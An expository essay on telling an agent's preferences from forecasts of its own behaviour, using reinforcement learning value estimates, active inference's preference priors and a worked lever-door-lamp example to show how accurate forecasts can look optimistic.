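# Accurate value estimates and apparent optimism: telling an agent's preferences from forecasts of its own behaviour

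## What does an on-policy value estimate predict?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Many agents also learn to predict how much reward they will collect. That amount depends partly on what the agent itself will do, so an agent that has become good at getting something will, if its predictions are accurate, predict that it will get it. An onlooker could mistake this for wishful thinking, or for a goal that the agent stores as a prediction. Telling these apart requires knowing exactly what the agent is predicting.

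### States, policies and returns

At each step the agent is in a *state*, meaning everything about its situation that bears on what happens next. It takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1, and smaller values make later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return if $\gamma = 0.9$, and 1 if $\gamma = 1$.

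A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses actions in each situation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions of two kinds of value that go with a policy. The value of a state is the expected return for an agent that starts there and follows $\pi$. The value of an action is the expected return for an agent that takes that action first, whatever $\pi$ would have chosen, and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

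$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a].$$

The first is an average of the second, weighted by how often the policy picks each action:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

An *on-policy value estimate* is a learned approximation to $V^\pi$ or $Q^\pi$, where $\pi$ is the agent's own current policy. The superscript is easy to overlook, and this causes most of the confusion about these estimates. A state has a value only relative to a policy. As *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) puts it, every policy has an associated value function.

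A value estimate also counts only future reward, so a high value doesn't mean that the agent is well off. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft that gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent unlocks each of 22 achievements. They then paired observations from early and late in the game and swapped their inventories. In 89.1% of the pairs, both observations had a lower predicted value with the late-game inventory than with the early one. An inventory full of tools goes with a low value because the agent has already collected most of the available reward.

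### The lever, the door and the lamp

A small example shows where the apparent optimism comes from. An agent stands in front of a lever and a closed door. If it presses the lever, the door opens with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, the door opens with probability 0.1. An open door gives a reward of 1, a closed door gives 0, and the round ends. There is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

The action values follow at once, because the reward is 1 exactly when the door opens:

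$$Q(\text{press}) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9, \qquad Q(\text{not press}) = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1.$$

The agent presses 95% of the time. That figure is less arbitrary than it looks. Under a common exploration rule, the $\epsilon$-greedy policy, the agent takes the action with the higher estimated value with probability $1 - \epsilon$ and otherwise picks at random. With two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it presses in 0.9 of the rounds by choice and in another 0.05 by luck of the draw. So

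$$V^\pi = 0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86.$$

In a thousand typical rounds, the agent presses in 950, and the door opens in 855 of those. It doesn't press in the other 50, and the door opens in 5 of them, for a total of 860 rounds in which the door opens.

A second agent in the same room presses the lever half the time, so its value is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. The lever, the door and the reward of 1 for an open door are the same for both agents, and so are the action values. The gap of 0.36 between the two agents' values comes entirely from how often they press. An agent that presses with probability $p$ has a value of $0.1 + 0.8p$.

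Last, add a lamp on the wall. It lights in half of all rounds, whatever the agent does, and it pays nothing.

| Probability of pressing | Door opens | Lamp lights | $V^\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The second and last columns agree only because the reward for an open door is exactly 1. If the reward were 10, the 95% agent's value would be 8.6, but it would still find the door open in 86% of rounds.

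In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same arrangement to train language-model agents on text-based tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The only reward is an undiscounted 1 at the end if the agent completes the task within 40 steps, so the value of a state is the current policy's probability of success from there. That value changes as the policy changes, just as the door's value rises from 0.5 to 0.86 when an agent starts pressing more often.

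### How experience fixes the number

Nobody hands the agent these probabilities. It has to fit its estimate to what happens, and there are two basic ways to do so.

*Monte Carlo* estimation waits until the round is over and moves the estimate a small way toward the return:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[G_t - V(s_t)],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the 95% agent starts with an estimate of 0.5 and $\eta = 0.1$. The door opens, and the estimate rises to 0.55. Next round the door stays shut, and it falls to 0.495. On average each round moves the estimate by $\eta\,(0.86 - V)$, which is zero only at 0.86. An estimate of 0.95 would sink by about 0.009 per round. With a fixed learning rate the number keeps jittering around 0.86, and with a suitably shrinking one it settles there.

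*Temporal-difference* learning doesn't wait for the end. It moves the estimate toward the next reward plus the estimated value of the next state:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)].$$

Splitting the round into two steps shows how this works. The agent first presses or holds back, and then the door opens or stays shut. The value of the state just after a press becomes 0.9, and the value of the state just after holding back becomes 0.1. The agent's estimate in front of the lever moves toward 0.9 in 95% of rounds and toward 0.1 in the rest, so it ends up at 0.86 again.

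Both rules lower the estimate after a disappointing outcome by the same mechanism that raises it after a good one. In both, the agent's habits also affect the estimate without any explicit step to include them, because the agent averages over rounds in which it mostly pressed.

This makes the learning *on-policy*. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines on-policy methods as those that evaluate or improve the same policy that makes the decisions. Off-policy methods evaluate or improve a different policy, so they can learn from old logs, human demonstrators or a conventional controller, but they are usually less stable.

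Two textbook algorithms differ in just this respect. Suppose a short corridor leads to the lever, with nothing to do in it but walk. Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm, updates an action's value toward $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent will actually take next. Q-learning, an off-policy one, uses $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, the value of the best next action. If the agent goes on pressing 95% of the time, Sarsa gives walking down the corridor a value of 0.86 and Q-learning gives it 0.9. Neither number is wrong. The 0.86 predicts what this agent will get, slips included, and the 0.9 predicts what an agent that always pressed would get. (Q-learning can also overestimate for an unrelated reason, when it takes the maximum of noisy estimates.)

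An off-policy prediction can also be about a worse policy. From its own thousand rounds, the 95% agent can work out what pressing half the time would earn. It averages its success rates when pressing (855 out of 950) and when holding back (5 out of 50), which gives 0.5. But the rate for holding back comes from only fifty rounds, and an agent that never held back would have no data for it.

### Value functions and world models

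A *world model* is a learned predictor of what comes next, given the situation and usually the action. For the room, it would contain three probabilities: 0.9 for the door opening after a press, 0.1 for the door opening otherwise, and 0.5 for the lamp. These don't depend on how often the agent presses the lever. We can compute the value from these probabilities, the payment for an open door and a policy, but we can't recover the probabilities from 0.86 alone, because a door that opens 86% of the time regardless of the lever would give the same value.

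The "usually" in that definition matters because a predictor that doesn't take the action as input can base its forecast only on the situation. If it learns from the 95% agent's rounds, its forecast for the door will be 0.86, which looks like a fact about doors but also depends on the agent's policy. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists action-conditioning, which means predicting how the environment changes in response to specific actions, among the properties that distinguish a world model from predictors in general. Even with the action as input, a model that learns from an agent's own behaviour can be less accurate about other policies, as He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found for the game-playing system MuZero in *What model does MuZero learn?*

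A value function can also leave out whole parts of the world. The lamp gives no reward and affects nothing that does, so $V^\pi$ is the same whether the lamp lights half the time or always. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that models that give the correct value for every policy can still differ from the environment, and from one another, in features that have no bearing on reward, and that planning with any of these models still yields an optimal policy. So to compare an agent's prediction about the door with its prediction about the lamp, we have to get the lamp prediction from somewhere other than the value function.

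The distinction is less clear in trained networks. Naderi and colleagues tested whether their Crafter agent's *critic*, the network that estimates value, had learned rules of the game even though it was trained only to predict return. In Crafter a diamond is useless without an iron pickaxe. They edited game states to add or remove each item and compared the critic's outputs. The critic gave the state with both items the highest value in 95.61% of cases, ahead of diamond alone, pickaxe alone and neither. A network that merely associated diamonds with reward shouldn't do that. Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model. That seems a little strong for the sense used here, since the critic outputs one number and doesn't predict the next state. But it has evidently learned the rule about pickaxes, at least as far as the rule affects this agent's reward.

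Gao and colleagues combine a separate world model and critic. At each step, their agent sampled four candidate actions, the world model predicted the observation each would bring, and the critic valued the result. Executing the highest-valued candidate raised success to 66.4%, from 54.4% when the agent simply sampled its actions. A majority vote among the four candidates reached 56.9%, and using the true next observations instead of predicted ones reached 70.4%. But choosing actions by their estimated value changes the policy. The critic had learned its values from the agent that simply sampled its actions, so an accurate estimate for that policy would be too low, on average, for the agent that used it to choose.

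### What "accurate" means

From here on, a value estimate is accurate if it matches the average return the agent gets when it follows its own policy. The 95% agent's 0.86 is accurate because 860 doors open in a thousand rounds. The estimate doesn't determine the return in any single round, which is either 1 or 0, and it doesn't describe how often doors open for agents in general. An observer who pictured an agent pressing at random would expect 500 open doors and might call 0.86 inflated, but he would be checking the estimate against the wrong agent's behaviour.

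This is a fairly weak standard in one respect. Suppose the 95% agent put the door's chance at 0.5 when it leaves the lever alone, but the true chance is 0.1. Its overall value estimate would be $0.855 + 0.025 = 0.88$. An error of 0.4 about the action it seldom takes shifts the on-policy estimate by only 0.02.

Real critics are also much less accurate than the ones in the example. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of actions available at the same state, their critic gave the more successful action the higher value in 57% of 195 pairs, where chance would give 50%. They had estimated each action's success from only three continuations, so some of the disagreement may come from noise in those estimates. In the quarter of pairs where the critic's two values differed most, it was right 71% of the time. The example of the room with the lever deliberately uses a perfect estimate, so if 0.86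 still looks optimistic there, error can't be the explanation.

The 0.86 could be a belief, or more exactly a *forecast*, a prediction that is meant to match what happens and is revised when it doesn't. The learning rules above favour that reading. But the number also has reward built into its definition, and an agent that picks actions by their estimated values presses the lever because 0.9 is more than 0.1. In that role it looks like a *preference*, a state that ranks outcomes and guides action towards the higher-ranked ones, whether or not they are expected. Some theories of behaviour write the goal itself as a probability distribution over outcomes, called a *preference prior*, in which case the same number could be both a wish and a forecast. And someone who knows only that the estimate is 0.5 for the lamp and 0.86 for the door, which happens to lead to reward, may guess that the agent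 is simply biased towards good news.

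## Why would control over an outcome be used as a test for goals?

The idea that a favourable prediction could be a goal comes mainly from *active inference*, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues. In this theory, an agent presses the lever because, in a sense, it already expects an open door, and pressing makes that expectation come true. Expecting a lit lamp would achieve nothing, because none of the agent's actions affect the lamp. So if goals are expectations, it seems natural to look for them among the outcomes the agent controls.

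### Acting to make a prediction true

An active inference agent predicts what it will observe using a *generative model*, which assigns probabilities to the states of the world, the observations they produce and the effects of actions. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) defines the *surprise* of an observation $o$ as $-\log P(o)$. Suppose the agent in front of the lever gives an open door a probability of 0.975. With natural logarithms, the surprise is 0.03 for an open door and 3.69 for a closed one. Surprise is usually too hard to compute exactly, so the agent minimises an upper bound on it, the *variational free energy*.

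When the door is shut, the agent can reduce the mismatch in two ways. It can lower its prediction of 0.975, as a reinforcement learner would lower a value estimate after a worse outcome than it predicted, or it can press the lever. Which it does depends on *precision*, the weight it gives a prediction relative to sensory evidence. If the prediction is imprecise, the agent revises it toward the evidence, but if it is very precise, the prediction stays fixed and only action can remove the mismatch.

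Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), describe the mechanism for a simple movement. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of an arm that is already up. The arm is still down, so there is a prediction error, which reflexes remove by contracting the muscles. The prediction was false when the brain made it, and it had to be false to cause the movement. This is why Wiese (2017) titled a paper *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*.

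### Where the preference prior sits

Raising an arm doesn't require the brain to compare alternatives. For choosing between plans, newer versions of active inference use a score, the *expected free energy*, and the agent favours plans that score low. (Many papers call a fixed sequence of actions a "policy". "Plan" is clearer, since a policy in the usual sense can respond to what happens along the way.) Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, compare four formulations of the score. One of them gives a plan $u$ the score

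$$\text{EFE}(u) = \underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}\big[F(o \mid u)\,\|\,C(o)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{F(s \mid u)}\big[\mathbb{H}[P(o \mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

Here $F(o \mid u)$ is the agent's forecast: how likely each outcome is if the agent carries out the plan. $C(o)$ is the preference prior, which serves as the agent's goal. The risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,

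$$D_{\text{KL}}[F\,\|\,C] = \sum_o F(o \mid u)\,\ln\frac{F(o \mid u)}{C(o)},$$

which is zero when the forecast matches the preference and grows as they come apart. The ambiguity measures how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the state of the world. Some versions also give credit to plans that would teach the agent something.

In the room, the agent sees the door plainly and already knows the probabilities, so only the risk matters. Let the preference prior be 0.975 for an open door and 0.025 for a closed one. Then

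$$\text{risk(press)} = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.975} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.025} \approx 0.07,$$

$$\text{risk(not press)} = 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.975} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.025} \approx 3.00.$$

The agent gives each plan a probability proportional to $e^{-\text{EFE}}$. (The full rule also depends on how well each plan fits the observations so far, which is the same for both plans before the round starts.) The probability of pressing is $e^{-0.07}/(e^{-0.07} + e^{-3.00})$, or about 0.95.

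So if this agent picks plans with these probabilities, it behaves just like the 95% agent, and its accurate forecast for the door is also 0.86. But it also has a preference prior for the door, which is 0.975. If someone cut the cable behind the lever, so that the door opened in only 10% of rounds whatever the agent did, experience would lower the forecast to 0.10 but leave the preference prior at 0.975.

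The designer usually has to supply that 0.975. Sajid and colleagues use a softmax function to derive such numbers from utilities. A utility of 3.66 for an open door and 0 for a closed one gives $e^{3.66}/(e^{3.66} + 1) \approx 0.975$. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, conclude that specifying a preference prior is effectively designing a reward function. Sajid and colleagues point out, however, that a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while an agent that matches a distribution tries to visit states in the preferred proportions.

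A low risk score also doesn't show that the agent expects to get what it prefers, because uncertainty can lower the score. Torresan and colleagues trained agents to cross a 3×3 grid from one corner to the opposite one. Only 6 of the 256 possible plans reached the goal. Agents without intermediate goals came to give some failing plans better scores than successful ones. They had rarely tried those failing plans, so their forecasts for them were nearly flat, and a flat distribution is closer to a sharply peaked preference than a distribution with its peak in the wrong place. Likewise, in the room, an untried button that the agent thinks has a 50% chance of opening the door has a risk of 1.16, which is lower than the risk of leaving the lever alone.

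### The dark room

The *dark room problem* is a standard objection to *predictive processing*, the family of theories that includes active inference. If an agent's only aim were to avoid prediction error, it would seem to do best in a dark, empty room, where it could always correctly predict darkness, but people don't choose to live that way. The journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published an exchange about the problem in 2020.

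Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answered that our predictive models "can (must) be optimistically biased". A person's model may keep predicting adequate blood glucose throughout a famine. In a dark room without food, that prediction would become increasingly wrong until the person left to find something to eat. This optimism has limits because someone who expects too much is soon disappointed and loses confidence in later expectations.

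Van de Cruys and colleagues also took up the harder question of when an agent should change the world and when it should change its mind. Philosophers call this *direction of fit*. A belief should change to match the world, whereas the world should change to match a desire. Van de Cruys and colleagues see no essential difference between the two kinds of state. They argue that a prediction's direction of fit can keep changing, and that it depends crucially on how confident the agent is that it can reach the predicted state through its own actions. Their example is a child who sees herself as a maths whiz. The prediction works as a goal while she thinks she can live up to it. When she discovers that she isn't that good at maths, she revises it, and it becomes more like a belief.

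An earlier review, *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* (2014), tied goals to attainability by defining them as the outcomes we "realistically expect (hope)" to reach. By this definition, a confident prediction of an open door would count as a goal in the room, because the agent has a lever. A confident prediction of a lit lamp would have no such support, so it would fall to 0.5 like any other belief.

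The famine example fits this rather badly, though. The starving person keeps predicting adequate glucose even when food is scarce, which Van de Cruys and colleagues explain by saying that some bodily predictions have high precision from birth. So in their account, high precision makes a prediction act as a goal, and confidence that the outcome is attainable is only one of the things that can raise precision. They also mention habit and social learning. A hunger striker's political expectations can temporarily outweigh the expectation of food.

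Sun and Firestone, whose article had opened the exchange, weren't satisfied with this answer. Their response, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, adds a thermostat and an intravenous drip with the right electrolytes to the room. The body's expectations are now all met, yet it seems unlikely that anyone would stay. Perhaps people would leave because they also expect to see friends and go on hikes. But Sun and Firestone argued that calling these expectations "optimistic" presupposes desires, since to be optimistic is roughly to predict that what you want will happen. An optimistic ascetic predicts a day of solitary meditation and another optimist predicts a feast, because they want different things. A theory that tries to replace desires with predictions therefore can't use optimism to explain action without bringing the desires back in.

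Sun and Firestone's other objection bears more directly on tests for goals. Suppose you are going out for the evening and predict, knowing yourself, that you will drink too much. You might bring less cash or ask friends to keep an eye on you. If predictions cause people to fulfil them, this one should make you drink more, and your friends, who now expect it too, should encourage you. But people often try to prove their own predictions wrong. Sun and Firestone considered two replies. One is that you don't really know what you predict, which they found implausible because it requires extreme ignorance of oneself. The other is that your true prediction is "I'll overdrink, or I'll prevent it", which they thought left too much freedom in choosing the alternatives.

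This is the better of the two arguments, because the drinker has real control over the outcome, predicts it accurately and wants the opposite. Similarly, an agent in the room could prefer the door shut but press the lever 95% of the time out of habit. Its accurate forecast for an open door would be 0.86, the same as for an agent that loves open doors.

Expected free energy avoids this problem. The drinker forecasts that a night out with a full wallet will probably end badly, and the preference prior gives that outcome a low probability, so leaving most of the cash at home has a lower risk. But this works only because the forecast and the preference are now separate, which is more or less what Sun and Firestone said the theory would need.

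### One state or two?

Junker and colleagues argue that the literature contains two theories that its contributors seldom distinguish. In *optimistic* predictive processing, there are only precise predictions that resist revision, and these function as desires. In *preference* predictive processing, the agent scores plans by their expected free energy. Standard implementations of this second theory store beliefs about the environment in two probability tables, A and B, and preferred outcomes in a third, C.

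Their example is an agent that prefers to see red and explores a world in which everything is blue. As it learns to expect blue, A changes but C doesn't, so the agent still prefers red. Junker and colleagues call such an agent *Humean*, after the view that action requires both a belief and a distinct desire. On their account, a state counts as desire-like if it guides the choice between plans and the agent updates it independently of its beliefs about the environment.

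Some proponents of active inference would disagree. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's 2022 textbook describes a preference for a course of action as simply a belief about what the agent expects to do and encounter. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this literature just means a probability distribution, and that a distribution's direction of fit depends on how the agent uses it. That seems right, since writing a goal as a probability doesn't turn it into a forecast.

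The distinction can disappear again if the agent learns its preferences by tallying the outcomes it encounters and coming to prefer the common ones, a method that Junker and colleagues criticise. They imagine a diner who picks dishes at random, happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that he likes spaghetti and eats it for the rest of his life. In the simulations that introduced the method, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles. If the 95% agent tallied its own rounds like this, its preference for an open door would move towards 0.86. The preference and the forecast would then be the same number, learned from the same evidence, and nobody could tell them apart from the numbers alone.

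Keeping goals and beliefs in one state causes a different difficulty. *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) takes up the objection, from *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), that a single prediction can't be both a goal and an up-to-date belief, because giving more precision to a prediction means giving less to the senses. Yet speakers monitor and correct their movements as they make them. Not everyone accepts that two states are necessary. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, calls the dichotomy between belief and desire unnecessary and treats desire as a hierarchy of inferences, while Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, start from the idea that the brain gives some predictions priority over others.

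### Do preferences belong in the generative model?

The same disagreement appears in the mathematics. Champion and colleagues hold that prior preferences aren't part of the generative model. The model already implies a probability for each observation, which generally differs from the preferred probability, even though some papers write both as $P(o)$. They therefore define a *forecast distribution* for what the agent expects and a *target distribution* for what it wants to reach.

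The separation isn't complete under a common assumption they also examine, that observations are linked to states in the same way in both distributions. This assumption limits what the agent can coherently prefer to see. If it looks at the door through fogged glass and misreads it one time in ten, it can't have the target of seeing an open door 97.5% of the time, because even a door that was always open would look open only 90% of the time.

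*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) takes the opposite approach, keeping the objective and changing the model. It multiplies the generative model by a preference prior, so that planning becomes ordinary probabilistic inference on the enlarged model. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) also changes the model rather than the objective. This approach is elegant but has a known hazard called *optimistic inference*, in which an agent that reasons from the assumption that it will reach its goal can end up believing that chance events will go its way, whatever it does.

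The room shows how large the effect can be. Pressing and not pressing start out equally likely. We multiply the probability of each combination of action and outcome by the preference prior, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The resulting agent presses with probability 0.88 and expects an open door with probability 0.975, although the door would open in about 80% of rounds. When it leaves the lever alone, it puts the chance of an open door at 0.81, where the true figure is 0.1. If the agent also had a preference of 0.975 for a lit lamp, the same procedure would raise its prediction for the lamp from 0.5 to 0.975.

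In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) explain that this kind of inference can commit to lucky states that the policy alone couldn't produce. They add a correction from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues that penalises plans which rely on luck. In three grid worlds, agents with both this correction and the terms that reward seeking information did better than agents that lacked either one. So an agent with preferences in its model can avoid being deluded about chance, but this takes an extra step.

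### The controllability test

Together, these claims suggest a way to identify goals from predictions alone. Nobody seems to have published it as a formal test, so this is a reconstruction based mainly on what Van de Cruys and colleagues say about attainability. The *controllability test* compares an agent's predictions about welcome outcomes that it can influence with its predictions about welcome outcomes that it can't. Favourable predictions indicate a goal if they are confined to the outcomes the agent can influence, and a biased belief if they cover both kinds.

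To apply this to the room, we need a reason for the agent to prefer the lamp lit, so for this test we assume that a lit lamp also gives a reward of 1. It still lights in half of all rounds. We also need a baseline for "favourable", which comes from a *reference policy*, the policy an observer compares the agent with. If the reference policy presses the lever half the time, the baseline is 0.5 for both the door and the lamp.

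| What the prediction is | Door (the agent can influence it) | Lamp (the agent can't influence it) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Not favourable: about 0.5 | Not favourable: about 0.5 |
| Preference prior | Favourable: above 0.5 | Not favourable: about 0.5 |
| Biased belief | Favourable: above 0.5 | Favourable: above 0.5 |

Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy (2025) give a formal model of the row for biased belief in *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*. They model human optimism as a bias towards positive outcomes in the *likelihood*, the part of the generative model that links observations to hidden states. Their model produces this optimism without a special preference, and in their simulations exposure to negative events during development can erode it. There is no obvious reason why such a bias would be limited to outcomes that a person controls.

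The row for the preference prior is less well supported because it depends on how the agent stores its goals. It fits the view that predictions become goals when the agent is confident of fulfilling them. But an agent with a separate table of preferences can prefer a lit lamp as strongly as an open door. The preference for the lamp adds 1.16 to the risk of pressing and the same amount to the risk of not pressing, so it never affects what the agent does. Someone who read the table directly would find 0.975 for both outcomes and, by the rules of the test, would mistakenly diagnose a biased belief. Optimistic inference without the correction would lead to the same mistake.

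If the observer instead asked this agent what it expected to happen, it would answer 0.86 for the door and 0.5 for the lamp. These answers match the pattern in the preference row, but both are forecasts. An accurate forecaster with no preference prior would give the same answers if it pressed the lever 95% of the time. The "about 0.5" for the door in the forecast row therefore holds only for an agent that opens the door no more often than the reference policy does.

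## Why does an accurate forecaster look optimistic about what the agent controls?

An agent's prediction can be above the baseline and still be accurate if the agent presses the lever more often than the reference policy does. We can split the gap between prediction and baseline into two parts to see how much of it this difference in behaviour explains.

### Forecast error and policy effect

Let $\hat{p}$ be the probability that the agent predicts for some outcome, $p_\pi$ the true probability when the agent follows its own policy, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the true probability under the reference policy. Then

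$$\hat{p} - p_{\text{ref}} = \underbrace{(\hat{p} - p_\pi)}_{\text{forecast error}} + \underbrace{(p_\pi - p_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{policy effect}}.$$

This follows from subtracting $p_\pi$ and adding it back. The *forecast error* is the difference between the prediction and what happens. The *policy effect* is how much more often the outcome occurs with this agent than with one that follows the reference policy. If the forecast is accurate, the forecast error is zero, and the policy effect accounts for all of the apparent optimism.

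For the 95% agent, and a reference policy that presses half the time, the figures are

$$\text{door: } 0.86 - 0.50 = 0 + 0.36, \qquad \text{lamp: } 0.50 - 0.50 = 0 + 0.$$

When the agent makes only one choice, the policy effect is how much more often it presses multiplied by how much difference a press makes. For the door that is $0.45 \times 0.8 = 0.36$, and for the lamp it is $0.45 \times 0 = 0$. The second factor is zero for anything the agent can't influence, so the lamp has no policy effect, however often the agent presses and whichever reference policy we choose.

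So any accurate forecaster that presses more often than the reference policy will show the pattern that the controllability test counts as a sign of a goal. (The split also works for value estimates, with expected returns in place of probabilities.)

The size of the gap doesn't reveal its parts. The first three agents below all put the door's chance 0.36 above the baseline.

| Agent | Prediction | True probability | Forecast error | Policy effect | Gap |
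|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses 95% of the time | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 | +0.36 | +0.36 |
| Presses 70% of the time | 0.86 | 0.66 | +0.20 | +0.16 | +0.36 |
| Presses 50% of the time | 0.86 | 0.50 | +0.36 | 0 | +0.36 |
| Presses 95% of the time | 0.50 | 0.86 | −0.36 | +0.36 | 0 |

The agent in the last row looks realistic because it predicts exactly the baseline, but it badly underrates its own prospects. To tell these agents apart, someone has to count how often the door opens for each one.

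Fisher and colleagues make a similar distinction within active inference. They say that active inference agents have a generic optimism bias, because these agents always select plans in the belief that the best-scoring plan will bring about what they prefer. The optimism bias proper is the belief that good outcomes are more likely than they are. Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, give the example of someone who overestimates the chance of having a good time at a party. By this definition, only the agents in the second and third rows are optimists. The generic bias isn't quite the same as a policy effect, because an agent can wrongly believe that its plan will work.

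### The squeak and the passive network

Suppose the lever squeaks whenever the agent presses it, and never otherwise. The squeak earns no reward and doesn't affect the door. An accurate forecast for the squeak is 0.95, and the reference policy would produce it in half of all rounds, so the policy effect is $0.95 - 0.5 = +0.45$. This is larger than the door's +0.36 because the squeak follows every press, whereas the door sometimes stays shut. Yet nothing in the agent's reward or preferences favours squeaking. If we used this gap to measure desire, we would rank an action's by-products above its purpose whenever the purpose was less certain.

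Limiting the test to welcome outcomes would exclude the squeak, which isn't one, but the observer would then have to know what the agent welcomes before applying the test. Sun and Firestone made much the same complaint about calling predictions "optimistic".

*Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024) treats the squeak's problem as a general one. Someone who puts a coin into a coffee machine gets coffee, spends the coin, and uses some water and electricity. These effects all occur together, so even complete knowledge of the causes wouldn't reveal which of them the person wanted. An effect that could mislead an observer may be a step towards the intended effect, a result of it, or a separate effect of the same action. For example, people who take up sport to get fit also lose weight, which helps make them fit, and live longer as a result of being fit. They may also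 win medals, which are related to fitness only because sport causes both. The squeak is like the medals, while the movement of the cable behind the lever is like the weight loss. If every press moved the cable, that movement would also have a policy effect of +0.45.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under a different action would make that action just as good. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were sure to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. He knew this would happen but didn't intend it, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. In the room, the agent would have no reason to press the lever if the door opened just as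 often without a press, but it would have the same reason to press if the lever squeaked anyway. We can't infer this from 0.95 or 0.86, because it depends on what the agent would have reason to do in different circumstances.

A network with no motives can produce the same figures. Suppose it is trained on recordings of the 95% agent to predict what will happen in each round. It never acts or receives a reward, and its training penalises only wrong predictions. After enough rounds it will predict 0.86 for the door, 0.95 for the squeak and 0.5 for the lamp. Subtracting the baseline gives +0.36, +0.45 and 0, the same as for the agent. If the agent in the recordings had pressed only 5% of the time, the network would have learned to predict 0.14 for the door, but it would still have had no preference about whether the door opened.

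*Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability* models human learners with a similar kind of predictor. Its "Spectator" model predicts the next state from the current state alone, while its "Actor" model also uses the action. A third model estimates how controllable the environment is from the difference between the two predictions. If the agent in the room always pressed the lever, however, both models would predict 0.9 for the door in every round, and the difference would be zero even though the lever still worked.

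The passive network's expectations could still become goals. Junker and colleagues describe a 2009 simulation in which Friston and his colleagues first showed an agent the correct sequence of actions without letting it intervene. Once they let the agent act, its expectations began to function as goals, and it made its observations match the sequence it had learned.

### Goals that come true

Good calibration does not rule out that a prediction is a goal, because a goal that the agent reliably fulfils is also accurate. A prediction of 0.86 that matches the frequency of open doors could be either a forecast or a goal.

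Suppose an active inference agent has a preference prior of 0.86 for an open door and can choose any rate of pressing. It chooses the rate with the lowest risk. Pressing 95% of the time makes the forecast exactly 0.86, which reduces the risk to zero, and every other rate has a higher risk. The agent therefore presses 95% of the time, and the door opens in 86% of rounds. An observer who found the preference prior and compared it with the record would measure a forecast error of zero.

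An observer could tell that a preference prior of 0.975 was not an accurate forecast, because this door can't open more than 90% of the time, however often the agent presses. With the door opening in 86% of rounds, the observer would measure an error of 0.115. So checking calibration can rule out a goal that the agent falls short of, but not one that it achieves.

Fisher and Hohwy's account suggests that calibrated goals should be common. They compare active inference to self-fulfilling prophecy, but a prophecy of drinking coffee will fail if there is no coffee around, and they expect contact with reality to remove false inferences gradually. If they are right, an experienced agent will mostly keep goals it can fulfil, and calibration will become less useful for spotting goals as the agent learns.

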